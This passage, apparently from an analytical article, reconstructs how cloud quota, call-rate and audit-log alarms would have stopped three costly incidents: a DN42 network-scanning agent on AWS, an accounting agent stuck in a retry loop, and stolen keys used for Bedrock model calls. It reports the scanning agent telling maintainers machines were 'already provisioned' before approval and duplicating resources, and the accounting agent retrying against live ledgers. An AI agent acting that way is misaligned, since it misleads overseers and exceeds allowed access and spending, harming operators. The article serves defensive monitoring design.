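| 9 May, by 08:47 | The agent asks volunteers to register it and mentions that its AWS key expires the following week |
| 9 May, after 13:08 | The agent submits a plan for hourly scans from five AWS machines |
| During the discussion that follows | The agent tells the maintainers that the machines are "already provisioned and standing by" |
| After about 24 hours | The operator stops the agent because of the charges on a card |
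| 10 May | An email in the operator's name asks for donations towards a bill of $6,531.30 |
| Later | AWS reduces the bill to $1,894 |

The 13:08 time comes from Lan Tian's chat log, where a member was still discussing what to do if the agent ever submitted a request. The accounts don't give the machines' start time, but the machines probably ran for a day at most.

The job would not have ended on its own in any practical time. The agent planned to scan about 10^36 addresses, and one member estimated that even a tiny block of them would take around a thousand years at the planned speed. The spending would also have continued after the key expired, because expiry does not stop machines the key has already started.

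### What the $6,531 paid for

The five machines were m8g.12xlarge instances with 48 vCPUs each, or 240 in total. At the 5 cents per vCPU-hour assumed earlier, they would cost $12 an hour, or $288 a day. AWS's *EC2 RHEL Pricing* lists the 32-vCPU model in the same family at 10.98 yuan an hour in China's Ningxia region, including a Red Hat Linux licence. At that rate, 240 vCPUs would cost a similar amount, about 1,976 yuan (roughly $280) a day. The five machines therefore account for only about 4% of the bill.

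Duplicate machines could explain more of the bill. InfoQ reports that the agent kept reapplying its template in CloudFormation, AWS's template service, and so duplicated the whole stack (the set of resources that a template creates). One DN42 member complained about "30 aws servers", though this may have been a figure of speech. Thirty machines of this size would cost $1,728 a day, about a quarter of the bill. The full bill would have required about 113 machines running for the full 24 hours, or nearly 23 copies of the original five.

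Network traffic is another possible cause. Lan Tian describes a silent consensus among members to waste the agent's tokens and AWS resources, and one section of the post is about wasting its egress traffic, the data that leaves AWS. At 9 cents per gigabyte, a typical starting price in AWS's US regions, one machine sending at its full 22.5 gigabits per second would cost about $911 an hour. Seven hours at that rate would produce nearly the whole bill.

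The agent probably did not send that much traffic. The operator was still asking members to approve the request to join after stopping the agent, so it may never have had a working connection to the network. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, reports excessive scanning traffic but attributes most of the bill to the repeated deployments. Cross also mistakes Lan Tian for the operator, so neither claim is very reliable.

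The cause of most of the bill therefore remains unknown, and it matters because quota metrics count some of the candidates and not others.

| Possible cause | Whether a quota metric counts it |
|---|---|
| Duplicate machines | Yes, in the vCPU count for standard on-demand machines |
| Load balancers | Trusted Advisor checks them, up to a day late; the quota's UsageMetric field would show whether CloudWatch does too |
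| Lambda functions | CloudWatch counts calls, but there may be no count of resources |
| Data sent out of AWS | No, because the vCPU count doesn't change with traffic |

Load balancers and Lambda functions cost little when idle, so they probably account for a large share of the cost only if they handled a lot of traffic. For quotas that CloudWatch doesn't track, DevToCash's *Build an AWS Service Quota Agent* (2026) recommends using a program to count the resources.

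The amount is also uncertain because it comes from someone who was asking strangers for cryptocurrency, and tutorialoflife did not verify it. One commenter quoted there could not tell whether the whole episode was real or performance art.

### Which alarms would have fired

The accounts don't give the operator's quota. If all five machines ran on demand in one region, the quota was at least 240 vCPUs, far above the default of 5 mentioned earlier. The reconstruction below shows how an 80% alarm would have behaved under several possible quotas.

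| Quota in vCPUs | Utilization with five machines | Launch that triggers the alarm | Highest daily cost of machines this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 94% | 5th machine, in the original stack | $288 |
| 320 | 75% | 6th machine, in the second copy | $346 |
| 512 | 47% | 9th machine, in the second copy | $576 |
| 1,920 | 12.5% | 33rd machine, in the seventh copy | $2,304 |
| 6,000 | 4% | 101st machine, in the 21st copy | $7,200 |

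With a quota of 256 vCPUs, the alarm would have fired while the agent was still building its first stack, and AWS would have refused every machine after that. Under that quota, though, machines could not have cost close to $6,531 in a day. If duplicate machines in one region caused the bill, the quota must have exceeded 5,400 vCPUs, and the 80% alarm would have fired after about 20 copies. If the machines were spread over several regions, each regional count would have been lower and an alarm might not have fired.

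An absolute alarm avoids this problem. The operator had no obvious need for large machines, so 8 vCPUs might have been a sensible threshold. The first 48-vCPU machine would have triggered the alarm about 2 minutes after it started running, whatever the quota.

The bill averages $272 an hour over 24 hours. If the operator had stopped everything 15 minutes after the first machine started, the cost would have been about $68. If the alarm had arrived at night and the operator had slept through it for 8 hours, the cost would have been about $2,200. Both figures are probably too high if the agent added its copies gradually, because the hourly cost would have been lower at the start.

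This alarm would also have worked if traffic caused most of the bill, because stopping the machines would have ended the traffic. But the notification might have been misleading, because it would have reported 240 vCPUs, which cost about $12 an hour, when actual spending was many times higher. A separate alarm on NetworkOut, the metric for data sent by each machine, would have shown the traffic behind the difference.

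An alert on the template would have been more specific. InfoQ recommends watching the audit log for CreateStack, the call that creates a new stack. Applying a template to an existing stack updates it, so the agent had to create new stacks to duplicate its resources. An alert on a second CreateStack call within an hour would have caught the duplication within minutes, including the load balancers and functions that a vCPU alarm doesn't count.

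The operator had none of these alarms, as far as anyone has reported, and learned about the spending from a card charge a day later. The operator then proposed starting a smaller agent with a restricted AWS key and a bandwidth limit of 100 megabits per second. The restricted key is a good idea if it prevents the agent from starting large machines. The bandwidth limit would reduce traffic costs but would not stop the agent from creating duplicate machines.

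### An accounting agent that kept retrying

The second incident involved no new machines, as far as the published account shows. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a case from a report by Google Cloud and its security subsidiary Mandiant. A global financial-services company had assigned an agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger. The agent found a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping, and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in under an hour. The incident cost about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

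An allocation alarm would not have fired because there were no new machines to count, but a rate-quota alarm could have detected the calls. If the agent took the full hour, it averaged 250 calls and $833 a minute.

Whether a percentage alarm would have fired depends on the rate quota, which isn't in the account. Utilization would have been 83% with a quota of 300 calls a minute, just enough to trigger an 80% alarm, but only 25% with a quota of 1,000. With a quota of 100, the provider would have refused most of the calls and limited the spending to $333 a minute, assuming it didn't charge for refused calls.

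As with machines, a fixed threshold just above normal use is more reliable. If the agent normally made fewer than 20 calls a minute, for example, the loop would have crossed an alarm threshold of 50 in its first minute.

Churchill doesn't identify the API or the company's cloud provider, so the next reconstruction covers both AWS and Google Cloud. On Google Cloud, it allows 10.5 minutes for an alert: 1 to sample the rate metric, 4 for the reading to appear and 5.5 for the alert calculation. An automatic response takes 3 minutes on AWS and 2 on Google Cloud, in line with the permission-change delays described earlier.

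| Alarm and response | Time until the calls stop | Spent | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS call count, automatic | 5 minutes | $4,167 | $45,833 |
| AWS call count, person | 15 minutes | $12,500 | $37,500 |
| Google Cloud rate metric, automatic | 12.5 minutes | $10,417 | $39,583 |
| Google Cloud rate metric, person | 23.5 minutes | $19,583 | $30,417 |

If the loop ran for about an hour, even the slowest combination would have saved more than half the money. But "under an hour" could also mean 20 minutes, in which case the agent spent $2,500 a minute. A person responding to the Google Cloud alert would then have been too late to stop the loop, but an automatic response on AWS would still have saved $37,500.

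Churchill argues that a spend alert would have been useless here, and that the agent needed a hard limit that the software checks before each paid call. The argument is right about billing alerts, because their data would have arrived hours after the loop ended. If Churchill also means alarms on the number of calls, the argument is too strong, because those alarms could have gone off while most of the money was still unspent.

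Churchill's limit would still have saved more money. In his example, the agent stops at its 200th call, after losing about $667 at an average of $3.33 per call. The limit works without anyone receiving or responding to an alert, but somebody has to build it into every route the agent can use to spend money. A provider's rate metric covers all calls to an API, including those from a program that the team forgot to limit. Both the limit and an alarm on that metric are worth having for an agent that can spend $833 a minute.

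Neither control would necessarily have protected the ledger. The agent had direct write access to the company's billing databases, so it could have disrupted transactions in its first few calls. Churchill recommends that such an agent only propose corrections, which another check or a person then applies.

### Stolen keys and $14,000 of model calls

In the third incident, which InfoQ reported in July, attackers took access keys from a machine at a three-person agency and used them to call Claude models through Amazon Bedrock. The agency normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month, but AWS charged it $14,000 in a single day. This was a theft rather than a runaway agent, but it is still a useful test because an agent can also run up charges by calling a language model in a loop.

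The agency had expected to pay less than $100 to experiment with a chatbot that was supposed to use Haiku, a cheaper Claude model. But its keys gave full access to Bedrock, and AWS had enabled all models by default since 2025, so the attackers could use more expensive models without changing any setting.

Again, there would have been no allocated resources for an allocation alarm to count. InfoQ contrasts this kind of theft, in which access to a model can be resold directly, with cryptocurrency mining, where an intruder has to start machines and run them for days to make money. As model calls make up more of what agents and thieves buy, vCPU alarms will probably cover a smaller share of runaway spending.

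An alarm on calls to the model would have been much better. The audit log records Bedrock's InvokeModel call, so CloudWatch probably counts it too. The threshold could have been very low, because the account had made only a few test calls. If the attackers spent the $14,000 evenly over a full day, they spent $583 an hour, and disabling the keys after 15 minutes would have limited the loss to about $146. If they spent it in 4 hours, the loss would have been about $875.

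Anomaly detection scoped to Bedrock, one of the remedies InfoQ mentions, might not have helped, because AWS's version excludes Claude models. Limiting the keys' permissions to Haiku would have been a simpler precaution. The attackers could still have used Haiku, but each call would have cost less, and any attempt to use another model would have produced an error that could trigger an alert.

A similar theft on Google Cloud shows that this can happen to careful users too. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes Jesse Davies, an AI consultant who used separate keys for each project, two-factor authentication and audit logging. An attacker found a forgotten key in a published project and made more than 60,000 requests overnight. The bill was about $18,392, although Davies had set a budget of about $7 and a spending cap of $1,400. If the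 requests were spread over 8 hours, they averaged at least 125 a minute, and an alarm on a normally idle key would have caught them within minutes.

Davies's requests cost about 31 cents each on average, compared with $3.33 for the accounting agent's, so the number of calls is a poor guide to cost. Where a provider publishes token counts, an alarm on tokens per minute tracks spending more closely, because token use also rises when an agent makes a few very long calls.

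### What published incidents can show

The reconstructions show that the right alarm could have arrived in time, but not how often alarms work in practice, because people rarely publish cases where an alarm worked. For example, if the DN42 operator had received an alarm and stopped the original five machines after 15 minutes, the machines would have cost $3, and there would have been no request for donations and no press coverage.

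Collections of incidents have the same bias. Vectara's *awesome-agent-failures*, a public GitHub list, gathers failures by design. A reader could count the entries that had no alarm, but not the runaways that alarms prevented or the false alarms a team investigated for each real one.

One case on the list is evidence against relying on detection alone. Two agents, one analysing and the other verifying, sent work back and forth for 11 days and cost $47,000 in API charges. The entry describes this as "observability without enforcement", which suggests that the team had monitoring but nothing that stopped the agents. The agents spent an average of only $178 an hour, so an alarm that arrived in 2 minutes would have saved nearly all of the money, but only if someone had acted on it.

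The reconstructions assume that a person responds in 13 minutes, which is probably too optimistic. The DN42 operator gave an agent full access to an AWS account and apparently set no spending limit, and someone that careless might also ignore an email about vCPUs. Automatic responses depend less on the operator's attention, but the operator has to set them up first.

The reconstructions are also less precise than they could be because none of the three published accounts includes the relevant quota or minute-by-minute usage. For DN42, even the main cause of the bill is unclear. The customers could have found most of this information in their own metrics and bills. Cloud providers have it for many more cases, since customers ask for refunds after incidents like these, as the DN42 operator evidently did.

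A provider could use those records to compare accounts with and without quota alarms. The comparison would have to account for careful customers being more likely both to set alarms and to give their agents fewer permissions. A company with many agents could collect useful evidence on a smaller scale by recording every quota alarm, including false ones, with its cause, the burn rate when it fired and the time until someone stopped the machines.
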